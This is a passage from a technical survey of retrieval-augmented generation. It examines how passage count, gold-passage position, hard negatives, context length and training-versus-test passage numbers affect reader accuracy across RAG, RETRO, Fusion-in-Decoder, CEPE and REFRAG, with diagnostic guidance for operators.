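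A 100-word passage is roughly 150 tokens, so 3,750 tokens is about 25 passages and 30,000 is about 200. The stronger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o fell by 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 fell by 3.9, but Gemini gained 6.2 points on a set of school mathematics problems. The paper's figures for Claude are hard to interpret because two of the four tasks have identical results.

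These tasks also differ from ordinary retrieval. The information in an MMLU item is the problem statement, which the model has to reason about, while many factual questions only require it to copy a name or date. Length may do less harm on such factual questions.

If length is the problem, the model can first quote the relevant evidence and then answer in a new, short prompt containing only the quotation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a test of finding answers among many documents, GPT-4o's largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. The method requires a second call to the model, and it depends on the model quoting the right text. On the document test, the open models often failed to do so and scored lower than with the ordinary prompt.

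### The position of the gold passage

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) made the relevant passage's position the best-known suspected cause of worse answers. Liu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a prompt of irrelevant ones and found that models used it best near the beginning or the end. A year later, Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 18 distracting passages. It scored 38% when the gold passage was next to the question, 23% when it was furthest away and 18% when it was in the middle.

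By 2025, the effect was smaller, at least in short lists. Cuconasu and colleagues moved a relevant passage through five slots, where slot 5 is nearest to the question. In some prompts, all the other passages were weak distractors, and in others one was a hard distractor. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 7B:

| Relevant passage in slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
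| Hard distractor in slot 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Hard distractor in slot 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Without a hard distractor, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and the drop was larger when the distractor was in slot 5, where the relevant passage would have been most useful. The Llama 3 models were less sensitive to position than Qwen, possibly because they can answer many of the questions from their training alone. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 92% on TriviaQA without any passages.

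Reordering the passages is a cheap remedy, since it requires no training. Jin and colleagues place the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list and the lowest-ranked in the middle. The passage with rank i goes to

$$\text{position}(i)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd}\\[2mm] k+1-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

With six passages, the order becomes 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. This reordering made almost no difference for short lists but consistently improved accuracy for long ones, across two retrievers, two readers and two sets of questions.

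Cuconasu and colleagues found little benefit from reordering passages, but they tested only the top 5 and top 10, where Jin and colleagues also saw little benefit. Cuconasu's team compared several orders with random shuffling, including one tailored to the positions each model used best, and only one comparison showed a significant difference. Their explanation is that relevant passages and hard distractors both rank high, so any rule that moves one to a favoured position tends to move the other there too. The evidence for long lists is mixed, since Lyu and colleagues saw no gain from putting the best passages at both ends of a 100-passage prompt.

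Reversing the list, so that the top-ranked passage comes last, is worth a quick test. With five reranked passages, Qwen scored 68.5% in the retriever's order, 71.3% in reverse and 71.0% after shuffling. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored between 74.3% and 74.6% in all three orders.

### The number of separate documents

The same amount of text may be harder to use when it comes from more sources, which can repeat or contradict one another. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Documents, Same Length* using MuSiQue, where each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which are needed to answer it. They cut the 20 paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the necessary ones. Each time, they kept the total length the same by extending the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same articles. The necessary information stayed in about the same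 place.

Most of the six models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models. The Qwen2 models scored about the same at every document count, and slightly better with 8 or 10.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of competition. Removing a paragraph also removes a hard negative on a related subject, and the text that replaces it comes from an article already in the prompt. Some of that text continues a gold paragraph and could make that paragraph easier to understand. A stricter test would keep every word and change only the boundaries, for example by presenting five consecutive paragraphs of an article as one document instead of five.

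### Can random passages help?

If hard negatives do harm because they resemble the gold passage, unrelated passages should do less. Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could even improve the answers. Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, found no setting in which added passages improved on the gold documents alone. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

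| | Cuconasu and colleagues | Leto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions, short answers | ASQA, ambiguous questions with long answers |
| Readers | Llama 2 7B, MPT, Phi-2 and Falcon, compressed to 4 bits | Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B |
| Evidence | One gold passage | Five gold documents |
| Added passages | Up to 18 at random | Five, grouped by similarity to the question |
| Where added | Before, around or after the gold passage | After the gold documents |
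| Required answer | At most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the answer is missing; output cut off at 15 tokens | A concise written answer with citations |
| Main result | Llama 2 rose from 56.4% to 58.6% with 14 added before the gold passage | Mistral fell from 50.7% to between 39.7% and 43.5% |

The position of the added passages accounts for part of the disagreement. Leto and colleagues put them between the gold documents and the question. With that arrangement, Cuconasu and colleagues also saw Llama 2 get worse, from 56.4% to 34.7% with 18 random passages. However, MPT improved and Falcon got worse in all three arrangements.

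Leto and colleagues also found that adding documents similar to the question did no more harm than adding less similar ones. Mistral scored 49.9% with the documents ranked 5th to 10th added and 49.2% with those ranked 95th to 100th. This seems to contradict the results on hard negatives, possibly because the studies filtered documents differently. Leto and colleagues excluded only gold documents, whereas Repantis and colleagues and Jin and colleagues excluded any passage that contained the answer string. Some of the higher-ranked documents in Leto and colleagues' test may therefore have contained useful evidence, which would offset the harm from the rest.

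In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) traced most of the reported benefit of adding random passages to the prompt and the output limit. After reproducing the original results, they gave newer language models the same prompt. Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. But with the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding random passages raised the score by making these placeholders less frequent.

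In the revised set-up, the researchers removed the five-token request and the NO-RES option, used each model's own chat format and allowed 100 tokens of output. The table gives accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages placed before it:

| Reader | Original prompt: gold only | Original prompt: with 14 random | Revised: gold only | Revised: with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
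| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised set-up, every reader scored much higher, and none gained from the 14 random passages. The passages lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points. With a different prompt that let readers reply that they were unsure, Qwen gained about 2 points from the random passages, but the other four readers lost accuracy.

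Cuconasu and colleagues also reported gains from adding random passages to retrieved ones. For example, adding 15 random passages to four from Contriever raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced this result but did not repeat the test with the revised prompt. The same output faults are a likely cause of the gain, since the four retrieved passages contained the answer for 48% of questions but Llama 2 answered far fewer correctly. Levy and colleagues also saw their larger models improve as random paragraphs were added, but nobody has checked those outputs for similar faults. An operator who sees random passages improve the answers should look for a fault in the prompt before adding any to a working system.

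### Finding the cause in a working system

An operator can use the same experiments to find out why a particular system gets worse. The operator needs two passage counts, such as 10, where the system does well, and 50, where it does worse. The test set should consist of all questions whose gold passage is in the top 10, not just those the system got wrong at 50. Some wrong answers become right whenever the model runs again, so any change would seem to help if the set contained only failures. As with any comparison of passage counts, the operator should run each prompt twice to allow for chance.

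| Test | Telling result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count blank, cut-off and "no answer" outputs | More of them at 50 passages | The prompt or the output limit, or too much caution | Correct the prompt, allow longer outputs, then measure again |
| Give the gold passage only | Accuracy is still low | The reader, the passage boundaries or the scoring | Longer passages, a better reader or corrected scoring |
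| Swap hard negatives for low-ranked passages | Accuracy recovers | Competition | A shorter list, better ranking, or training the reader on distracting passages |
| Move the gold passage | Accuracy depends on the slot | Position | Reverse the list, or put the best passages at both ends |
| Pad the 10-passage prompt | Accuracy falls | Length | Fewer or shorter passages, or quoting the evidence first |
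| Merge passages without changing the text | Accuracy recovers | The number of separate documents | Group passages by article |

Counting faulty outputs comes first because it needs only the saved answers and because these faults can distort all the other tests. The drop that Lyu and colleagues reported on science and mathematics questions came from blank outputs, and Llama 3's placeholders produced a false gain. Refusals should be counted separately. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 12.0 to 14.4 when the search missed the gold passage, compared with 16.9 to 19.3 on the same questions without any passages. The paper interprets the lower scores as a sign that the model abstained, and counting refusals could confirm this.

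The gold-only score is a practical upper limit for the remaining tests. If it is 62% and the system scores 60% with 50 passages, removing every negative would raise the score by only about two points, so the operator should work on the reader or the scoring instead. If a question needs several facts, the gold-only test should include all its gold passages.

The passages swapped in should come from far down the same ranking and match the originals in number, length and position. The operator should replace all the hard negatives, whereas Repantis and colleagues kept four. The operator should also check a sample of the removed passages by hand and, if many contain acceptable answers, correct the accepted answers before changing the retriever. A reranker alone may not solve the problem, because it can also move hard distractors towards the top.

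Two tests can show whether passage position is affecting accuracy. The first is to move the gold passage to the start, middle and end of the list and see whether accuracy changes. In a live system the gold passage is unknown, so the second test is to reorder the whole list by rank and see whether accuracy improves. If accuracy changes in the first test but doesn't improve in the second, hard negatives are probably moving into the favorable positions along with the gold passage.

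Padding should make the 10-passage prompt as long as the 50-passage one. It should go before the passages, so that they stay the same distance from the question. Blank space distracts the model least, but it is unlike anything in normal use. A single long, unrelated article is more realistic, though it may distract the model slightly. If the padding doesn't make answers worse, length is unlikely to be the cause at this scale.

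Merging works best on passages that were next to each other in the original article. The operator removes the headings between them and keeps all of the passages' text. Merging can change the order of passages in the prompt, so the comparison prompt should have the same passages in the new order but keep the headings.

The amounts recovered in separate tests may not add up to the whole loss. Llama 2 with the original NO-RES prompt is an extreme case: adding 18 random passages lowered its score by less than one point when the gold passage was next to the question, but by 22 points when the gold passage was furthest away. Testing length with the gold passage in only one of those positions would have been misleading. When two tests each recover part of the loss, the operator should try both changes together before choosing a remedy.

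## Giving a model more passages than it was trained with

Operators who increase the number of passages given to a trained reader often exceed the number it was trained with. Two comparisons help to decide whether this is wise, but studies often report only one. Let A(t, k) be the accuracy of a reader trained with t passages and tested with k.

- The **extra-passage gain**, A(t, k) − A(t, t), compares one reader at two test counts. An operator who cannot retrain the reader needs this figure.
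- The **training gap**, A(k, k) − A(t, k), compares two readers at the same test count. It tells a developer how much accuracy training with more passages would add.

Together they make up the gain that appears when the training count and the test count rise together:

$$A(k,k)-A(t,t)=\underbrace{A(t,k)-A(t,t)}_{\text{extra-passage gain}}+\underbrace{A(k,k)-A(t,k)}_{\text{training gap}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model trained with 10 passages scores 50% when given 10 and 53% when given 100, while a model trained with 100 scores 57% when given 100. If a paper reported only the 53% and the 57%, giving the first model 100 passages would seem to be a mistake, even though it raised that model's score by 3 points.

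The extractive readers described earlier sometimes did better with more passages than they were trained with. Yang and Seo's reader did best with slightly more passages than in training in one case and with far fewer in another. Cheng and colleagues' reader, trained with 16 passages, did better with 100 than with 20.

### RAG: the method of summing matters

Lewis and colleagues trained RAG with 5 or 10 passages, saw no significant difference between the two, and tested it with up to 50. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence kept improving with more passages, while RAG-Token peaked at 10. The changes were modest, since the whole plot spans about five points of exact match. They did not train a model with 50 passages, so it is unknown how one would compare with the models trained on fewer.

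The formulas may explain why the two versions differ. In both, the retriever's weights add up to one across the top k passages, so each added passage takes weight from the others. In RAG-Sequence, this shrinks every earlier passage's contribution by the same factor, which by itself doesn't change the ranking of the candidate answers. The added passages can push a right answer out of first place only if they give enough combined weight to the same wrong one. Passages that contain the right answer all add to its score, while hard negatives usually support different wrong answers.

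In RAG-Token, as shown earlier, passages that disagree about the whole answer can still combine on part of it, and this can get worse as passages are added. Take the question about the body of water between England and Ireland again. Suppose the Irish Sea passage has four times the weight of any other, and each of the others is about a different strait whose name ends in "Channel". Each passage gives a probability of 0.9 to the first word of its own name. For the second word, the Irish Sea passage gives 0.9 to "Sea" and 0.1 to "Channel", and the others do the reverse. These invented figures lead to the following probabilities:

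| | RAG-Sequence: "Irish Sea" | RAG-Sequence: "Irish Channel" | RAG-Token: "Irish Sea" | RAG-Token: "Irish Channel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passages | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10 passages | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With ten passages, RAG-Token still starts its answer with "Irish", but the nine other passages together outweigh the Irish Sea passage on the second word. RAG-Sequence gives the right answer with either number of passages.

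A real model is less easily misled, because it also uses what it learned in training. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it gave most of the weight to one document at the start of each book title, then spread the weight over all the documents after the first word. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the model could finish the titles from memory. The two versions are identical for one-token answers, so comparing them separately on short and long answers would test this explanation.

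RAG-Token's peak at 10 passages may result from training, since 10 is one of its training counts, but its method of combining passages can also produce such a peak by itself. REPLUG, which combines passages in much the same way, also peaks at 10 on Natural Questions without any training on retrieved passages. It runs a language model once for each passage and combines the predictions for the next word. *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (Yen, Gao and Chen, 2024) tested REPLUG with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Exact match rose from 31.3 with 5 passages to 31.5 with 10, then fell to 29.8 with 30.

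For longer answers, the effect depends on how the answers are scored. On MS MARCO, more passages raised RAG-Token's ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer, but lowered its BLEU-1, which measures the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. The trade-off was weaker for RAG-Sequence.

### RETRO: small gains from 2 pieces to 40

Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO with two retrieved pieces per chunk and tested it with up to 100. These are the bits per byte on web text (lower is better) for their smallest and largest models:

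| Retrieved pieces | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million parameters | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 7.5 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The small model improved with up to 10 pieces and the large one with up to 40, both well beyond the number used in training, but the gains from the extra pieces were small. With two pieces, as in training, the large model's score improved by 0.11, and 38 more pieces improved it by only another 0.02. With 100 pieces, its score was back to what it had been with two. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that the score may decline past 40 pieces because the later ones are of poorer quality.

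Training with more passages did not help in the paper's one comparison. A small model scored 0.858 after training with one passage, 0.822 with two and 0.847 with four. The paper describes four as bringing no substantial improvement. It doesn't give a test count for this comparison, so the result is only weak evidence about the training gap.

However, when Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned the largest RETRO model for question answering on Natural Questions with 20 passages, using more than 20 did not help. They contrast this with Fusion-in-Decoder, which kept improving up to 100 passages. They hypothesize that T5, the model underlying Fusion-in-Decoder, learned in its original training to rely heavily on the encoder's output, while RETRO relies more on the preceding text.

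This is plausible, but the two results may not be comparable, because Fusion-in-Decoder improved when it was trained and tested with the same number of passages. The RETRO paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers also retrained their model for each larger number. If they increased the number only at test time, the model may have failed to improve because it wasn't trained with that many passages, in which case more fine-tuning would help.

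In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) studied how RETRO uses retrieved text. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter version and sorted the test tokens by overlap, meaning the number of consecutive tokens, ending with the one to be predicted, that also appeared in a retrieved piece. Retrieval reduced the overall loss, a measure of prediction error, by 11%, almost entirely because of tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. At an overlap of five tokens, the loss was 6% of its level for tokens with no overlap. For tokens with no overlap, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance.

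If RETRO mainly copies, another piece helps only when it contains upcoming words that the earlier pieces lack. That would explain why the gains past two pieces are small, and could explain part of RETRO's trouble with answering questions. In running text, the last few words show the model where to continue copying. But an answer comes right after the label "answer:", which matches nothing in the passages, so the model has to find the right place from the question's meaning.

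Fine-tuning evidently taught RETRO to do some of this, since it scored 15 points higher than the model without retrieval. Norlund and colleagues also tested only two pieces per chunk, trained their model on about 2.5% as much data as the original RETRO, and did not test question answering. Their result makes the copying explanation more likely but cannot confirm it for 20 passages or more.

### Fusion-in-Decoder: a large training gap that closes quickly

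Izacard and Grave measured the training gap directly. They trained separate models with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 passages per question, then tested all of them with 100. They also trained the first four for another 1,000 steps with 100 passages, after the original 10,000 steps. These are the exact-match scores on the development sets:

| Training count | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
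| Natural Questions | 37.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions, after 1,000 more steps | 45.0 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | – |
| TriviaQA | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| TriviaQA, after 1,000 more steps | 64.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 | – |

The model trained with 5 passages scores 8.7 points lower than the one trained with 100 on Natural Questions and 6.6 points lower on TriviaQA. Training with 25 passages closes most of the gap. The extra steps reduce the 5-passage model's gap to 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.5 on TriviaQA. Differences of about half a point are weak evidence, since the 5-passage model scores slightly higher than the 10-passage one on TriviaQA after these steps.

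The short extra training also saves compute. Izacard and Grave reached 46.0 on Natural Questions with 147 GPU hours, compared with 425 for training with 100 passages throughout. Two models in the table scored 46.0, but they seem to have meant the one first trained with 25 passages, because its estimated training time is close to 147 hours. If the time per step is proportional to the number of passages, 10,000 steps with 25 passages take about 106 hours and 1,000 steps with 100 take about 43, for a total of 149. By the same estimate, the 5-passage model would reach 45.0 in about 64 hours, 15% of the time for full training, with a loss of 1.5 points.

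These scores do not measure how much a model gains from reading extra passages, because every model in the table read 100. The score of 37.8 alone does not show that the model trained with 5 passages would have done better reading 5.

The matched-count results reported earlier allow an estimate. Going from 10 to 100 passages in both training and testing added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA. Subtracting these from the scores at 100 gives an estimate for a model that both trained and tested with 10:

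| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 10, tested with 10 (estimate) | 43.0 | 58.7 |
| Trained with 10, tested with 100 | 42.3 | 61.1 |
| Trained with 100, tested with 100 | 46.5 | 64.7 |
| Extra-passage gain (estimate) | −0.7 | 2.4 |
| Training gap | 4.2 | 3.6 |

By this estimate, the model trained with 10 passages did better on TriviaQA when given 100, but about the same on Natural Questions. Extra passages may confirm an answer more often on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, which could outweigh the disadvantage of not having trained on long lists. On both tests, the model scored well below one trained with 100 passages.

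The estimate is an inference, and the paper gives the gains only as rounded percentages. Its plots of matched counts support reading them as percentage points. The vertical axes run from about 40 to 47 for Natural Questions and from 54 to 66 for TriviaQA, which leaves room for the estimated scores at 10 passages and lower scores at 5. If the gains were relative percentages, both curves would probably span a much smaller range.

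The Natural Questions plot starts at 40, so if it includes the 5-passage model's score when tested with 5 passages, that model lost at least 2 points when it received 100. On TriviaQA, the model trained with 5 passages scored 58.1 when it read 100 and probably between 54 and 58.7 when it read 5, so the extra passages probably changed its score by something between a 4-point gain and a 0.6-point loss.

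The paper has no results for these models between their training count and 100 passages. On Natural Questions, the model trained with 10 passages could peak at 20 or 30 and then fall to 42.3 at 100. Anyone using such a model would need to test small increases before ruling them out.

### Why extra passages may not transfer

All the models in the Fusion-in-Decoder table read the same 100 passages, and the one trained with 100 performed well. Poor passages alone therefore cannot explain the low score of the model trained with 5.

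**Attention spread over more text.** Attention weights add up to one, so every added token competes for a share. Suppose that a token in the gold passage receives 36 times as much attention as a token in any other passage, and that all passages have the same length. The share of attention on a single gold passage is then 36/(36 + k − 1):

| Passages (k) | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
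| Share on the gold passage | 90% | 80% | 60% | 42% | 27% |

A model trained with 5 passages could work well by giving the gold passage 36 times the attention weight of each other passage, and never need a larger factor. Keeping the gold passage's share of attention at 90% among 100 passages takes a factor of 891. Because attention weights are exponentials of the model's internal scores, the difference between the gold passage's score and the others' would only have to grow from 3.6 to 6.8. A fairly small adjustment could do this, which may be why 1,000 training steps closed most of the gap.

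Adjusting the scores without training may also be possible. In this example, multiplying them all by 1.9 would restore the 90% share. Yen and colleagues scaled attention scores according to input length in a test that involved finding one sentence in a long text. In question answering, scaling is risky because it also sharpens attention on a hard negative that scores higher than the gold passage.

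A model that reads all its passages in one prompt gives each token a position in the whole text. If the prompt is longer than any input in its training, the later tokens have positions the model wasn't trained on, and its predictions can break down completely. Yen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model has to choose between. LLaMA-2 was originally trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Its perplexity on scientific papers was 2.6 at that length and over 1,000 at 8,192 tokens.

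Encoding passages separately avoids unfamiliar positions in the encoder, because position numbering restarts with each passage. RETRO also gives every retrieved piece the same starting position relative to the text the model is writing, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain why its performance declines past 40 pieces.

**A lower share of gold passages.** The top 5 passages usually contain a higher proportion of useful ones than the top 100. A reader trained with 5 can do well by relying on most of what it receives, but doing the same with passages further down the list hurts its accuracy. A stronger retriever can make the decline start at a smaller number of passages. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that readers did best with one or two documents from its strongest retriever and about three from ColBERT. With BM25, they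 were still improving at five. The paper suggests that the ratio of useful text to noise explains this, but does not test the theory fully.

When a model encodes passages separately, adding more barely changes the representation of each one, but the model still has to combine them. RAG-Sequence does this with a fixed sum, which works the same way for any number of passages, and it went from 10 passages to 50 without trouble. Fusion-in-Decoder learns to combine passages through its decoder's attention, and the model trained with 5 passages had learned to do this only for short lists. When all the passages share one prompt, an added passage can also change how the model interprets the ones after it.

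### Parallel and compressed encoding

Two later designs aim to let an existing decoder-only model read more text than its training allowed. Both still work with many more passages than they had in training, but the extra passages improve their answers only slightly.

Yen and colleagues' CEPE adds a small encoder and cross-attention layers to LLaMA-2 and leaves the original weights frozen. In training, the encoder received 16 chunks of 256 tokens at a time, cut from ordinary long texts. For questions, the ten best passages went into the normal prompt and the rest into the encoder, two worked examples showed the model how to answer, and the passages were about 100 words long. The table compares CEPE on Natural Questions with the original LLaMA-2 and with LLaMA-2-32K, a version trained further on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens:

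| Passages (k) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPE | 32.3 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 32.3 | 31.2 | 30.4 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-32K | 30.6 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

CEPE's encoder held 10 passages at k = 20 and 50 at k = 60, so it first exceeded the 16 passages it was trained with between k = 20 and k = 30. Nearly all the improvement came before that point, and the later rise of 0.2 points is well within sampling error. On TriviaQA, the score stayed between 62.1 and 62.3 throughout.

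The curve may be flat because the encoder cannot use more than about 16 passages, or because passages ranked below 20 add little for any reader. Training a version with 50 passages would help to decide between these explanations. The design also protects CEPE from harm by extra passages, since the best ten stay in the prompt whatever the encoder receives.

The results for text prediction are similar. CEPE's average perplexity was 4.568 with 8 retrieved passages, 4.551 with 20 and 4.550 with 50. Yen and colleagues describe this as continued improvement, but perplexity got slightly worse on two of the seven kinds of text between 20 and 50 passages.

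*REFRAG* instead compresses the retrieved text. An encoder turns every 8, 16 or 32 tokens into one vector, and LLaMA-2 reads these vectors in place of the tokens. Training used 4,096 tokens of context, and the researchers tested the model with up to four times as many. Because the test texts differ from one length to the next, the fairest measure is how far the context lowers the logarithm of perplexity compared with having no context. Averaged over the four test collections, the reductions are:

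| Context | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens per vector | 0.160 | 0.179 | 0.147 |
| 16 tokens per vector | 0.146 | 0.169 | 0.165 |
| 32 tokens per vector | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.145 |

Every version benefits more from the context at twice the training length than at the training length itself. At four times the training length, the version with the lightest compression loses some of its advantage, probably because of the number of vectors, while the one with the heaviest compression still improves slightly. At 8 tokens per vector, 16,384 tokens become 2,048 vectors, four times as many as in training. These vectors and the 2,048 tokens the model has to predict fill all 4,096 positions in LLaMA-2's original window.

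*REFRAG* compares 8 retrieved passages with 80 in question answering and related tasks. The paper concludes that most tasks benefit from more passages, but for the version with 8 tokens per vector, scores rose on 7 of the 16 tasks, fell on 6 and stayed the same on 3. The score on Natural Questions rose from 23.0 to 24.2, while the score on StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no reasoning, fell from 75.6 to 71.1. The average over all 16 tasks rose by only about 0.1 points.

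In the same comparison, LLaMA-2-32K had an exact match of only 1.2 on Natural Questions with 80 passages, probably because it failed to answer in the required form rather than because of the number of passages. The same model scored 30.6 with 60 passages in Yen and colleagues' test. They gave it worked examples, whereas the *REFRAG* researchers fine-tuned their own model on question answering and used a stricter form of exact match. LLaMA-2-32K also scored 22.2% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

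Another test in *REFRAG* used questions about Wikipedia topics asked during a conversation. A fine-tuned LLaMA-2 scored 28.2 with no passages and 23.6 with ten, while *REFRAG*'s score fell only from 28.2 to 27.6. LLaMA-2's score fell because its context window was too small for both the passages and the conversation, so the software cut off part of the conversation. An operator who adds passages to a chat system should check whether they displace any of the conversation.

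### What the training count means for general-purpose models

Models released in 2025 or 2026 were usually trained on texts of many lengths, and their developers may never have set a number of passages. The nearest equivalent is the longest input used in training, but it is a poor guide to how many passages work best. Sixty of Yen and colleagues' passages total roughly 9,000 tokens, well below the longest inputs LLaMA-2-32K was trained on. Yet when the number of passages rose from 20 to 60, the model's score fell by 1.4 points on Natural Questions and rose by 0.9 on PopQA.

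Training on long documents seems to prepare a model for lists of retrieved passages, at least for predicting text. When Yen and colleagues trained CEPE with retrieved documents instead of consecutive pieces of long texts, its perplexity with 50 passages improved only slightly, from 4.55 to 4.50.

An operator can still measure the effect of changing the number of passages given to these models at test time, as Cao and colleagues did in the tests described earlier, which gave models such as GPT-5 between 5 and 100 passages. The operator usually can't measure the effect of the gap between training and test counts, because that would take a second copy of the model trained with a different number of passages. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B with 3, 8 and 16 passages from several retrievers.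 The best input depended on the questions, the model and the retriever as well as the number of passages, so a number that suits one model may not suit another.

The number of passages is harder to define for search agents, which run several searches before they answer. An agent that receives 5 passages per search and searches six times reads 30 in total. At 20 passages per search, it would read 120 if it searched as often, but it might stop sooner because it finds what it needs. Experimenters should therefore record the passages per search, the number of searches and the total, and compare each with the figure used in the agent's training, if the developer has published it.

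Components other than the reader can also be given more passages than they were trained with. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* describes a program that estimates whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. The program was trained on sets of at most 22 passages and then used on sets of up to 120. It corrects its scores for the size of the set. Extending that correction in a straight line past 22 passages gave a validation score of 0.664, while holding it constant from there on gave 0.730. The researchers adopted a third option, a learned curve for sets of more than 22, which scored 0.729. When the program is used, one part of it reads only the top five passages, and training that part on only the top five as well raised the validation score to 0.757. Together, the learned curve and the change in training raised the test score from 0.673 to 0.773.

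## Training a model to handle varying numbers of passages

A developer who can train the reader can prepare it for a range of passage counts. The developer has to decide how many passages each training example contains, how many of them are gold, where the negatives come from, and whether some examples have no gold passage. For Fusion-in-Decoder, the share of gold passages matters more than the number of passages.

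### The count and the share of gold passages

Izacard and Grave compared training on the top 5 passages with training on the top 100, which changed both the number of passages and the share of gold ones. In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) varied the two independently by assembling the passage lists themselves. For Natural Questions, they trained models with 10, 25 or 60 passages per question, of which one, two or three were gold, and tested each model on all nine combinations.

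A passage counted as gold if it contained an accepted answer and question-answering models could also find that answer in it. The negatives came from the same top 100 results but did not contain the answer. These are the exact-match scores with one gold passage in both training and testing:

| Training count | Tested with 10 | Tested with 25 | Tested with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.8 | 58.1 | 45.5 |
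| 25 | 70.3 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| 60 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 55.9 |

The scores are higher than usual because every list contained a gold passage and every question had at least three to choose from. The model trained with 10 passages lost 24 points when the list grew to 60, while the one trained with 60 passages lost only 10 points. Training with 60 passages lowered scores on short lists by 4 points. Training with 25 was a good compromise.

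With one gold passage in every list, however, a longer list also has a lower share of gold passages. The next table sorts all nine models by that share and gives their scores on the hardest test, one gold passage among 60:

| Gold passages in training | Share | EM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10.6 |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 24.1 |
| 3 of 25 | 12% | 33.3 |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 45.5 |
| 2 of 25 | 8% | 45.7 |
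| 3 of 60 | 5% | 49.2 |
| 1 of 25 | 4% | 54.1 |
| 2 of 60 | 3.3% | 53.2 |
| 1 of 60 | 1.7% | 55.9 |

The score rises almost steadily as the share of gold passages in training falls, regardless of the total number of passages. The models trained with 1 gold passage in 10 and 2 in 25 score nearly the same, although the second had two and a half times as many passages. The order reverses on an easy test with 3 gold passages in 10, where the model trained with 3 in 10 scores 93.0 and the one trained with 1 in 60 scores 77.4.

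A second experiment kept the share of gold passages constant and changed the total number of passages. On lists of 3 gold passages and 60 negatives, a model trained with the same numbers scored 74.4, and one trained with 1 gold passage and 20 negatives scored 71.5, so tripling the number of training passages per list added about 3 points. A model trained with 3 gold passages and 15 negatives scored only 63.5, although its training lists were nearly as long as the 21-passage ones.

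The number of passages had a large effect in very short lists. On the same test, a model trained with one gold passage and one negative scored 57.3, but one trained with two of each scored 27.5. Akimoto and colleagues suspect that labelling errors distort short lists the most. It is also possible that a model trained with two gold passages learns to look for an answer that appears in both, and so gets less practice at finding a single good passage.

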